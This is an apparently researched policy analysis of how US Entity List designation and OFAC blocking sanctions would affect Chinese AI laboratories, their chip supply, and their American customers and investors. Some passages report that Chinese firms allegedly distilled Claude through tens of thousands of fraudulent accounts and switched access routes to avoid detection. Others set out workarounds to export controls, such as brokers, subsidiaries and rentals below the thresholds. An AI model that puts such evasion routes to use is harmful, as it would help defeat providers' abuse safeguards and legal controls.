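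Suppose a laboratory in Chengdu owns 1,000 H200s and wants to buy 2,000 more. It also uses several thousand Huawei chips, rents 1,500 H200s from a Malaysian company, and has an account with an American cloud company whose servers are in Virginia. The rented cluster has a TPP of about 24 million, twice the threshold, and the rental began before the new rule.

The table compares the laboratory's position in December 2026 with what would happen if the government only listed it or only blocked it. It assumes that the listing covers all items subject to the export rules, with a presumption of denial and no footnote, and that OFAC grants no exemptions.

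| Supply | Unpenalised | Listed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 more H200s | The seller needs a licence, which officials consider case by case | The seller needs a licence, which officials presume they will deny | US persons cannot sell them, even with an export licence |
| 1,000 H200s it owns | It can keep using them | It can keep using them, but most American parts and unpublished software need a licence | It can keep using them, but US persons cannot supply or service them |
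| Huawei chips | Neither penalty applies | No direct effect on supply within China | No direct effect if no US person takes part |
| 1,500 rented H200s in Malaysia | The operator needs a licence by 17 February 2027 | The same deadline, with a licence less likely | The same deadline; the operator is not directly barred but risks losing banks and American suppliers |
| American cloud account | Generally allowed | Generally allowed, but downloading controlled software may need a licence | The company must stop the service and freeze any credit |

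The largest immediate difference is in the last row, where a freeze would close the American account at once and a listing would leave it mostly usable. For the Malaysian cluster, the remote-access rule threatens the supply even before either penalty applies.

If the Malaysian company cut the rental to 700 H200s, it would fall below the threshold, as long as no other Chinese customers or linked sites counted towards the total. A listing would not clearly forbid this smaller rental. A freeze would make it riskier, because the Malaysian company would have to avoid American banks and staff.

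### Smuggling and intermediaries

Some Chinese buyers already get AI chips from smugglers. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Earlier that year, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024.

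Either penalty would probably have a limited effect on smugglers. Someone who ships H200s to China without a licence is already breaking the law, whether or not the buyer is listed. A freeze might have somewhat more effect, because banks and shipping companies check OFAC's list carefully, but a smuggler who disguises the buyer would disguise a blocked buyer in the same way.

Intermediaries can also conceal who is using a chip that never reaches China. A Chinese company may rent from a broker, which rents from an operator, which leases space in somebody else's building. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms* links Speedmatrix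 and one other Malaysian company to Megaspeed. Such an arrangement was not necessarily unlawful before November. In such arrangements, listing the intermediary may disrupt a laboratory's computing more than listing the laboratory itself, because the intermediary needs the new hardware.

The remote-access rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so using a broker does not remove the licence requirement. But the broker's customers are hard to identify. An inspector can see that a server is missing from its rack, but not who is using a server that is still there. Commerce would need reliable customer records or help from the data centre.

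While the Affiliates Rule remains suspended, a listed laboratory's new subsidiary could buy an American-made network switch for its own use. It would still need a licence for advanced chips, because that requirement depends on where its parent is headquartered. A company that the laboratory's founders owned directly and ran from Singapore might fall outside the headquarters test, though a supplier would have good reason to ask where its managers worked. A majority-owned subsidiary would not help the laboratory get around blocking sanctions, because OFAC's ownership rule would block the subsidiary too.

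### Huawei's chips

Neither penalty would stop a Chinese laboratory from buying AI chips from Huawei, which has itself been on the Entity List since 2019. In May 2025 Commerce warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break the export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology without a licence. Enforcing this inside China would be very difficult.

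The gap in specifications between the chips is moderate. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has about three-quarters of an H200's processing performance and two-thirds of its memory speed. Huawei can compensate by connecting more chips together, if it has enough chips and electricity. Supply is a more serious problem, because the controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many advanced chips China's factories can make.

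Developers have also spent years adapting their software to Nvidia's chips, and moving a large training run to another system can cause failures that do not appear in smaller tests. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent problems, and returned to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's to run the finished model. Zhipu, however, announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei chips. Training an image model is a much smaller undertaking than training a leading language model, but the result suggests that a company on the Entity List can reduce its dependence on American hardware.

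A laboratory could also design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it, but the November rule restricts this option. Foreign factories must presume that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest controls, and Morrison Foerster notes that the rule gives them fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is based in China. The restriction applies whether or not the designer is on the Entity List.

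### How much do Chinese laboratories depend on American chips?

The most direct recent evidence concerns rented chips. Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months, and expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing, according to anonymous sources who spoke to The Business Times. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but one source said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag for Chinese models at up to nine months.

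These are forecasts, and the sources may have had reasons to make the restrictions look more or less damaging than they are. Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of overseas computing, but the rule allows licences and smaller rentals. A source attributed part of Zhipu's delay to American companies' improved defences against distillation. Even so, a company that expects to take twice as long without foreign data centres must depend on them heavily.

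Commerce added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, yet almost two years later a rule on overseas data centres could still delay its flagship model. The listing had evidently left Zhipu able to rent computing, as one would expect from Commerce's old position on cloud services. It also had not stopped the company from releasing competitive models.

Zhipu is also trying to use less computing. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two trillion to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times. If that is right, a laboratory could do more with the same number of chips, and might need only a cluster small enough to fall outside the remote-access rule.

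Listing Moonshot would mainly reduce its chances of getting licences for H200s and for large overseas clusters. Moonshot would lose all its overseas computing only if Commerce refused those licences and foreign data centres also turned away the smaller rentals that the rule still allows. Blocking would make data centres more likely to turn those rentals away, because even a small one could cause them trouble with an American bank.

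## What would each penalty do to US partners, customers and investors?

An Entity List designation restricts what American firms send to a company but generally leaves them free to buy from it, while blocking sanctions bar dealings in both directions. Suppose a software firm in Denver pays a Chinese laboratory $10,000 a month to use its AI model over the internet. The firm can keep paying if Commerce lists the laboratory, but if the president blocks it, the firm must stop unless OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, gives it a licence.

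The export rules restrict what a listed laboratory receives, not what it sells. Zhipu is on the Entity List, and Americans can still download its models. Press coverage sometimes gets this wrong. For example, ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) suggests that a listing would in practice cut Americans off from a laboratory's models unless they obtained a licence.

### Software, technical support and research

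If a listing covers everything subject to the export rules, an American supplier needs a licence to sell the laboratory any software to run on the laboratory's own machines, even an accounting package. For technical support, the rules control unpublished technical information but not the support work itself. A support engineer could talk the laboratory through a public manual, but would need a licence to email it an unpublished repair guide.

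Commerce has traditionally held that using software hosted on an American server, like renting computing power, is not an export. In June 2026, however, it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

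If Commerce applied this view to all hosted software, a listing would cut a laboratory off from American online tools as well as installed ones. The letters dealt with particular models, so suppliers of ordinary online software can probably still rely on the older position, though they would be wise to ask Commerce first.

Joint research can often continue after a listing, because the export rules do not cover research results that the participants are free to publish. An American professor could write a paper with a listed laboratory's scientists, but she would need a licence to lend them equipment or send them software she did not intend to release.

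Institutions may be more cautious than the rules require. After Commerce added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, the IEEE, a large engineering society, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing unpublished papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within days, once Commerce clarified the rules. Khawam's proposed exception for discussions about AI safety would help prevent such overreactions.

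Blocking would end technical support and joint projects unless OFAC licensed them. Even unpaid help counts as a service, so an American programmer who fixed a bug for a blocked laboratory could break the law. The developers who run Linux, the open-source operating system, faced this problem in October 2024, when they removed several Russians from their list of maintainers because of sanctions on the Russians' employers. Anyone could still download the code, including the parts those maintainers had written.

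An American journal could probably publish a blocked laboratory's finished paper, but an American university could not help run the experiments. The precedent for publishing is from 2004, when OFAC authorised Americans to edit and publish work by authors in Iran, Cuba and Sudan after publishers objected to its restrictions.

### Buying the company's AI service

A customer of a listed laboratory still has to be careful about what it sends. If an employee of the Denver firm pastes unpublished designs for one of the firm's products into a prompt, the laboratory receives them, and the firm may have exported technology to a listed company without a licence. The firm could avoid this by making sure its employees keep technical material out of their prompts.

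If the laboratory were blocked, Americans could not use even a free version of its chatbot, because sanctions orders usually forbid them to receive goods or services from a blocked person. Apple and Google would have to remove the laboratory's app from their stores unless they had a licence or an exemption applied.

Banks can generally process payments to a listed company unless they know the payment is connected with an illegal export, since the export rules also prohibit financing such exports. In October 2024, Commerce advised banks to check their customers against the Entity List and look for signs of illegal exports.

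An American bank would have to freeze a payment to a blocked company instead of returning it. If the Denver firm sent its monthly $10,000 by mistake, it would need a licence from OFAC to get the money back. The laboratory could also lose customers outside the United States, because Visa and Mastercard are American companies and could not process card payments to it from anywhere. It could still accept payments through Chinese networks, which its customers in China mostly use already.

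### Shares and private investment

Several Chinese AI developers are publicly traded. Zhipu and MiniMax began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. Baidu and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, trade in New York and Hong Kong. DeepSeek and Moonshot were still private in mid-2026, although ChinaTechNews reported in July that Moonshot was considering listing its shares.

Americans can generally buy and hold the traded shares now. Zhipu went public a year after Commerce put it on the Entity List, and being on that list did not stop Americans from buying its shares on the exchange. The main exception is that Americans may not buy shares of companies on a separate Treasury list, which covers companies linked to China's military and surveillance industries. The Treasury added SenseTime, a Hong Kong-traded developer of facial recognition and language models, to that list in December 2021. Khawam's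 plan includes the same Treasury list.

Private investment is more restricted. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from most private investments in a Chinese company that trains an AI model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Investors must report the deal if the model took between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. Training a model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or 2.9 × 10²⁴, operations. An American venture fund could therefore invest in that model's developer if it reported the deal to the Treasury, provided the developer had no larger model and did not design its systems for military or surveillance use.

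If the developer were put on the Entity List, the fund could not join the developer's next funding round, because the same rules prohibit otherwise reportable investments in companies on that list. The rules exempt shares traded on an exchange, so being on the list would matter much more to a private laboratory raising money than to Zhipu. It would not further restrict investment in a laboratory that had already passed 10²⁵ operations, since the rules would bar the investment anyway.

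If the president blocked Zhipu, Americans who held its shares could not sell them or collect dividends without permission. OFAC often gives investors time to sell to foreigners. When it sanctioned Rusal, a Russian aluminium producer with shares in Hong Kong, in April 2018, it first gave American shareholders about a month to sell, and later extended the deadline. But the shares lost about half their value on the first day of trading after the announcement.

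### How widely do American companies use Chinese models?

Many American companies use Chinese open-weight models without paying the developer or even having an account with it. In their report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China found that such models were widely used across the American economy. They examined three San Francisco companies in detail. None of the three had obviously broken any law, and the committees did not accuse them of breaking one in the parts of the report covered by Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

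Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built its coding model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model and sells it under its own name. Moonshot's role became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

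DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer or made a commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

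The committees also reported that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for sharing open models. This is a poor measure of American use because the figure does not appear to separate American users from foreign ones, and because a company can download a model once and run it millions of times, or have an automated system download the same file every night. The committees chose the three companies as illustrations, so those companies' experience does not show how much a typical business depends on Chinese models.

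The quality of the alternatives is better evidence that the demand is real. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the highest American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models. Running a model on its own servers also lets a company keep its data in-house and reduce its costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. A company that had to give up Qwen could switch to an American model, but it might get a weaker one or pay more.

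### Could a company keep using a blocked developer's open-weight model?

A listing would not stop an American company from downloading or adapting the laboratory's published models, or from selling products built on them. The company would only have to avoid sending the laboratory controlled items, such as an unpublished version of a model that the company had improved with its own technology. If the company published the improved weights for everyone, the laboratory could almost certainly download them too.

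Under blocking sanctions, American companies could not pay the laboratory for a licence, buy support from it or commission changes to the model. A company with a free copy already on its own servers would have a good argument for continuing to use it, but no court appears to have ruled on model weights, and OFAC does not appear to have issued guidance on them.

The closest precedent is Tornado Cash, a service that disguises the origin of cryptocurrency. After OFAC sanctioned it in August 2022, GitHub, the American code-sharing site, removed the service's source code and suspended its developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reposted the code for teaching and research. That September, OFAC advised that Americans could copy the open-source code, post it online and teach from it, as long as they did not make prohibited transactions with Tornado Cash.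 GitHub then restored the code.

Hugging Face, the American company that runs the most popular site for sharing models, hosts official accounts for many Chinese developers. Hosting an account is a service to the developer, so if a laboratory were blocked, Hugging Face would have to close its account or get a licence. Hosting copies uploaded by other users would be easier to defend under OFAC's 2022 advice. But that advice concerned reading, teaching and publishing code, and did not say that a company could build a commercial product on a blocked developer's work.

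Whether an American company could keep using a sanctioned laboratory's model may depend largely on the model's licence. OFAC ordinarily defines property to include copyrights, contracts and indirect interests of any kind. It could argue that the laboratory keeps an interest in every copy of its model through the licence, so the company must stop using its copy. This argument would be weaker for the many Qwen models that Alibaba released under the Apache 2.0 licence, because that licence is free, perpetual and irrevocable except against users who bring certain patent lawsuits.

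Some Chinese developers now keep more control over their models through new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. A company could not negotiate such an agreement with a blocked laboratory without OFAC's permission, and it could no longer pay any fees due under an existing one. The laboratory's continuing rights would also give OFAC a better basis for treating the model as blocked property.

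Subscriptions to Anysphere's product would probably be lawful if Anysphere owed Moonshot nothing, because customers would be paying an American company for software it had changed substantially, and no money would reach Moonshot. If Anysphere owed Moonshot a share of its revenue, it would have to stop those payments and might have to stop using the model, since it would be relying on a contract with a blocked company. OFAC's 50 percent rule would not settle whether Anysphere could keep selling the product, because the rule concerns who owns a company, not how much of a product came from someone else.

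### The exemption for informational materials

The emergency powers act does not let the president regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988, after the government had used sanctions to stop Americans from receiving foreign publications, and expanded it in 1994. It now applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and covers, but is not limited to, publications, films, photographs, compact discs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds.

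The U.S. House of Representatives' published text of H.R. 8283 lists three exceptions in section 5(b), none of them for informational materials. The exemption would probably apply anyway, because the president would be acting "pursuant to" the 1977 act, which places those materials outside his powers. The government might argue that Congress meant the three exceptions to be complete, but that would be a difficult argument because the bill does not give the president a separate blocking power free of the older act's limits.

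An American company could argue that published weights fall under the exemption for informational materials. They are a file of numbers that anyone can download, much like the contents of a CD-ROM, and Congress chose language broad enough to cover new formats. The exemption excludes certain export-controlled information, which suggests that Congress expected it to cover technical material. That exclusion applies only to exports, so it would not affect an American who downloaded a model from China.

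Two rulings on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, support a broad reading. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania suspended parts of the first Trump administration's ban on the app. The government said it was restricting business services, such as app stores and hosting, not the videos. Both judges concluded that the ban would probably still regulate informational materials indirectly, which the act forbids. Congress later passed a TikTok law that did not rely on the emergency powers act.

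The government could reply that model weights differ from videos because companies use the weights to run systems that write software or answer customers, and nobody reads them to learn what their author thinks. The act's examples are mostly things that people read, watch or listen to. A court might therefore treat the weights as a tool, even if it accepted that the text they produced was information.

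OFAC also interprets the exemption narrowly in its regulations, which generally do not exempt materials "not fully created and in existence" when the transaction took place. A finished model would pass this test, but a paid chatbot probably would not, because the laboratory's computers produce each answer after the customer asks for it. The regulations also exclude "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of informational materials from the exemption. OFAC might use that wording against a company that used its own data to train a blocked laboratory's model further, although the rule is easier to apply to Americans who edit a sanctioned author's work for him.

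A company could also invoke the First Amendment. Courts have treated some source code as protected speech, but that may not extend to model weights, because programmers can read source code and nobody can get much meaning from billions of numbers. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) calls it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin 2026) finds that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the government little room to regulate open-weight models. A lawsuit would therefore be likely if OFAC tried to stop Americans from using an open-weight model.

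### Van Loon and ownerless code

A company that lost on the exemption could still argue that its copy of the model was not the laboratory's property. The closest precedent is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the appeals court ruling on Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash used smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a cryptocurrency network. Its developers had permanently given up the ability to change or remove some of them. Six users sued, arguing that OFAC could not block software that belonged to nobody.

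The Fifth Circuit agreed. The emergency powers act lets the president block "property", and the judges held that property must be capable of being owned. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the unchangeable programs could not be owned because nobody could exclude others from using them. The court also found that the programs fell outside the Treasury's own definition of property, as 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024) explains. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

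Published weights resemble these programs in that, as Khawam notes, developers lose control of their weights once they publish them. Moonshot, for example, could not delete a copy from an American company's server. But a model's developer usually keeps some legal rights, even if it cannot easily enforce those rights. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that the ruling may not help organisations that retain some control over their networks. A court could say the same of a developer that licenses its weights, updates the official version and charges large users.

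The comparison is also weak for a more basic reason. Nobody could own the Tornado Cash programs, but the copy of a model on DoorDash's server is property, because DoorDash can own it and stop others from using it. The dispute would be over whether the Chinese developer still had an interest in that copy, and *Van Loon* is of little help on that question. DoorDash would do better to argue that an irrevocable free licence had left the developer with no meaningful interest.

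*Van Loon* binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere are in San Francisco, where judges could follow the decision but would not have to.

On these arguments, a company that already runs a free copy under a permissive licence could probably go on using and adapting the model after a freeze, although its lawyers might reasonably tell it to ask OFAC. Downloading a later version from the blocked laboratory would be riskier, because the company would arguably be receiving something new from a blocked person. The courts could take years to resolve the uncertainty, but OFAC could remove most of it in a day by issuing a general licence, which authorises a type of transaction for everyone.

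### The burden of screening, and how to reduce it

Industry groups have objected to the cost of complying with H.R. 8283, especially for cloud companies, a concern Just Security considered legitimate. Putting a laboratory on the Entity List would require cloud companies, model-sharing platforms and services that resell access to AI models to check their dealings with it and its affiliates. If the laboratory were blocked, they would also have to check payments, hosting and licences, and companies that had built products on Chinese models would face "hard questions".

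Large companies routinely check customers' names against government lists. Finding out which models are inside their own software is harder, because an engineer may have downloaded a model without a contract or payment, or a supplier may have renamed a Chinese model before reselling it. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* recommends an inventory of base models, customised versions and the small add-on files that change a model's behaviour. But before Composer 2's origin became public, even a careful inventory would not have revealed its connection with Moonshot to a company that relied on it.

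The House committees proposed an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains. This would make screening easier if suppliers filled it in accurately. H.R. 8283 does not require one, and its public list of attackers would include companies and individuals but not the models derived from their work.

In July 2026, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies jointly opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to Caixin's *美财政部威胁制裁中国模型 硅谷200家企业联名反对* (2026). Neither penalty in the bill is such a ban. Putting a developer on the Entity List would leave its models available, but an asset freeze could have an effect similar to a ban on companies that did not want to risk breaking the law.

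Just Security replied that the government could limit the disruption through licensing policies, wind-down periods and general licences. Both departments have done this before. After Commerce listed Huawei in 2019, it issued a temporary licence so that rural telephone companies could keep their networks running, and extended it until August 2020. OFAC repeatedly extended its deadlines for winding down business with Rusal, and lifted the sanctions in January 2019 after the company's main owner reduced his control.

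Wind-down periods and general licences would suit most of these relationships. DoorDash's estimate that it would need six months to stop using its most deeply embedded model suggests that a 30-day wind-down would be too short for some companies, while a year would be ample for nearly all. A general licence could also let Americans keep using weights they had downloaded before the freeze. This would barely weaken the sanction, since the laboratory earns nothing from those copies. But companies could not count on either measure in advance, because H.R. 8283 does not require the government to offer them.

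The table assumes that a listing covers all items subject to the export rules and that neither Commerce nor OFAC has granted a licence.

| Relationship with the laboratory | Listed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying software and technical support | Needs a licence, except for published material; hosted software is generally allowed | Barred |
| Joint research | Allowed if the results are free to publish and no controlled items change hands | Barred, though publishing finished work is probably allowed |
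| Paying for its AI service | Allowed, but prompts must not contain controlled technology | Barred |
| Hosting its models on a US platform | Allowed | Barred for its own account; unsettled for copies from other users |
| Running a free copy of its model | Allowed | Probably allowed for an existing copy, but unsettled |
| Holding its publicly traded shares | Allowed | Frozen |
| Investing in it privately | Barred if Treasury's AI investment rules cover the laboratory | Barred |
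| Processing its payments | Allowed unless the bank knows of an illegal export | Banks must freeze them |

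## Would the US government impose the penalties?

As of 5 December 2026, the US government does not appear to have put DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax on the Entity List or frozen their property, although Anthropic accused all three in February of copying Claude. The government could already list them, and the departments on the End-User Review Committee have reportedly voted to list DeepSeek. The main obstacle has been the trade truce with China, and H.R. 8283 would not remove that obstacle.

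### The listings that Commerce did not publish

In June 2026, Reuters reported that the committee had approved DeepSeek, the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List, but that Commerce had not published the additions (published in Malay Mail as *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*). The committee approved DeepSeek and CXMT in 2025. One source said at least 75 of the approved companies were Chinese firms working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

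The sources were anonymous, and Commerce did not comment on DeepSeek or CXMT, but the public record fits the sources' account. Koren and Spicher (2026) analyzed the pace of additions to the Entity List for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*. They found that Commerce published additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, and none from October 2025 to 26 June 2026. At the earlier pace, it would have published about seven rounds in those eight months.

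According to Reuters' sources, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared escalating tensions with Beijing. The pause affected much more than AI. The unlisted companies included suppliers of parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland in September 2025, and dozens of firms that had sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. American exporters have heard of DeepSeek and can be careful with it, but they may know nothing about a small parts dealer until it is listed.

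The committee probably approved listing DeepSeek for reasons other than the copying that Anthropic described, since Anthropic made its accusation only in February 2026. In 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get American chips. These are more familiar grounds for a listing than distillation, but they were not enough to get DeepSeek's name published.

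### Additions resume, for chip diversion

Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November 2026 over suspected chip diversion. It is unclear whether these were the first additions since October 2025, because Koren and Spicher's count ends in June.

One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Apex may be the first Alibaba unit the US has listed. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Alibaba called the decision "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

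Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of copying. Johnson reported that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges with Claude over six weeks to Alibaba, through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, compared with the 16 million it had attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. But Commerce gave only chip diversion as its reason for listing Apex, and the listing does not cover Alibaba itself.

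| Company | Public accusations of copying in 2026 | Entity List, 5 December 2026 | Blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic and OpenAI | Reportedly approved in 2025, not published | None known |
| Moonshot | Anthropic and the White House | No known listing | None known |
| MiniMax | Anthropic | No known listing | None known |
| Alibaba | Anthropic | Only its subsidiary Apex, over chip diversion | None known |

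Commerce acted on Megaspeed under unusual political pressure. Less than two weeks earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over extramarital affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's board reinstated him hours before the listing. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not listing Megaspeed sooner. "Many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen," Bessent said. President Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China.

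The dispute suggests that the departments disagree about how much to risk for the truce. Commerce's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), describes the November rule on rented chips as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. So other parts of the government can evidently make Commerce act, at least during a scandal.

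Even then, the listing disappointed some supporters of tougher controls because Commerce left out the footnote that often extends such listings to more foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing could stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. Commerce replied that its rules already cover advanced AI chips made abroad. That is probably right for the most powerful chips, but the episode shows that Commerce can still decide much about a penalty after the committee has voted for it.

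### The accusation against Moonshot

The administration came closest to penalising a laboratory for copying in July 2026. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's recently released Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, which let it switch quickly between means of access to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had trained its models on Nvidia's GB300 servers, which it had either newly acquired or used through Thailand.

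As Johnson pointed out, Kratsios did not explain how the government knew any of this. Anthropic had at least published counts of accounts and exchanges in February. The statement about the servers is also less damaging than it sounds. Moonshot could hardly have imported GB300s into China legally, because they contain Blackwell chips, but renting them in Thailand was generally lawful before November 2026.

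Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment before his article appeared. It has since attributed K3's performance to original changes to its architecture. That may well be true, but it does not refute the accusation, because a developer can design a new architecture and still train the model on another model's answers. Moonshot concedes on its website that K3 performs less well overall than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, but K3 might be expected to fall short of Fable whether Moonshot distilled it from Fable or built it independently.

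The release dates are a better reason for doubt. Fable was still new when Kratsios made the accusation, and Anthropic had disabled it worldwide in June over Commerce's licence requirement. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the initial training of a model that size usually takes months, so Moonshot must have done most of it before it could have collected many answers from Fable.

However, developers usually distil later, when refining an existing model, and this can be quick. Suppose Moonshot had collected 32 billion tokens of Fable's answers, from 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each. Even if K3 used all its parameters for every token, which models of this size rarely do, training on those answers once would take 6 × 2.8 trillion × 32 billion, or about 5.4 × 10²³, operations. Five thousand H200s running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed could finish in about three days. The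 dates therefore make it unlikely that Fable was the foundation of K3, but Moonshot had time to improve K3 with Fable's answers. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

After the accusation, Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations, and Silicon Valley companies then jointly objected to a ban on Chinese models. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in September, the same month that American intelligence and security agencies warned about distillation. No listing over distillation had followed by mid-October, according to Zhou. Moonshot was not among the companies Commerce listed in November.

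The November rule on rented chips has probably hurt Moonshot more than any other action so far, and it would apply even if Moonshot had never sent a prompt to Claude.

### The trade truce and Chinese retaliation

The administration has reason to expect retaliation. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended restrictions to 20,000 more companies in China alone, according to an estimate cited by Koren and Spicher. Ten days after the rule took effect, Beijing announced new controls on rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric cars, missiles and industrial machinery. China refines most of the world's supply. Under the controls, a foreign manufacturer could have needed a Chinese licence to export its own products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value.

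Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. China suspended its new controls for a year but kept the narrower ones it had introduced that April. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and, according to Koren and Spicher, paused export control actions affecting China. The pause in listings therefore looks like one of the US concessions in the truce, whether or not the two presidents explicitly agreed to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's current suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on 10 January 2027, so the US government will soon have to decide again what to concede.

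China also retaliated during the truce, over a milder measure than either penalty in the bill. In June 2026 the Pentagon published an updated list of 188 Chinese military companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*). The list mainly affects the Pentagon's own purchasing. On 22 June, China's Ministry of Commerce barred Chinese exporters from supplying ten American companies with "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses). It also barred anyone abroad from passing such goods made in China on to those companies.

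The ten included drone makers and defence contractors, along with MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build an American supply of rare earths. A ministry spokesperson said the measure was a response to the Pentagon's list and was meant to protect national security and honour China's non-proliferation commitments, according to *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Beijing says the American accusations of copying are groundless.

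Beijing's response was limited, targeting ten companies in reply to a list of 188 and leaving the suspended rare-earth controls suspended. If Commerce put one laboratory on the Entity List, China might similarly restrict a few American firms. Freezing Alibaba's or DeepSeek's property would be a much greater provocation, since it would also disrupt payments, contracts and, in Alibaba's case, shares that Americans hold. Beijing's response to the November listings, which is not yet clear, will be a useful test because they included a subsidiary of one of China's largest technology companies.

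### Does discretion give leverage?

Supporters of discretion, such as Khawam, argue that a penalty is most useful before the government imposes it, because a laboratory that has already lost its American suppliers has less reason to cooperate. The president can also offer to lift or withhold a penalty in return for something else, such as rare earths.

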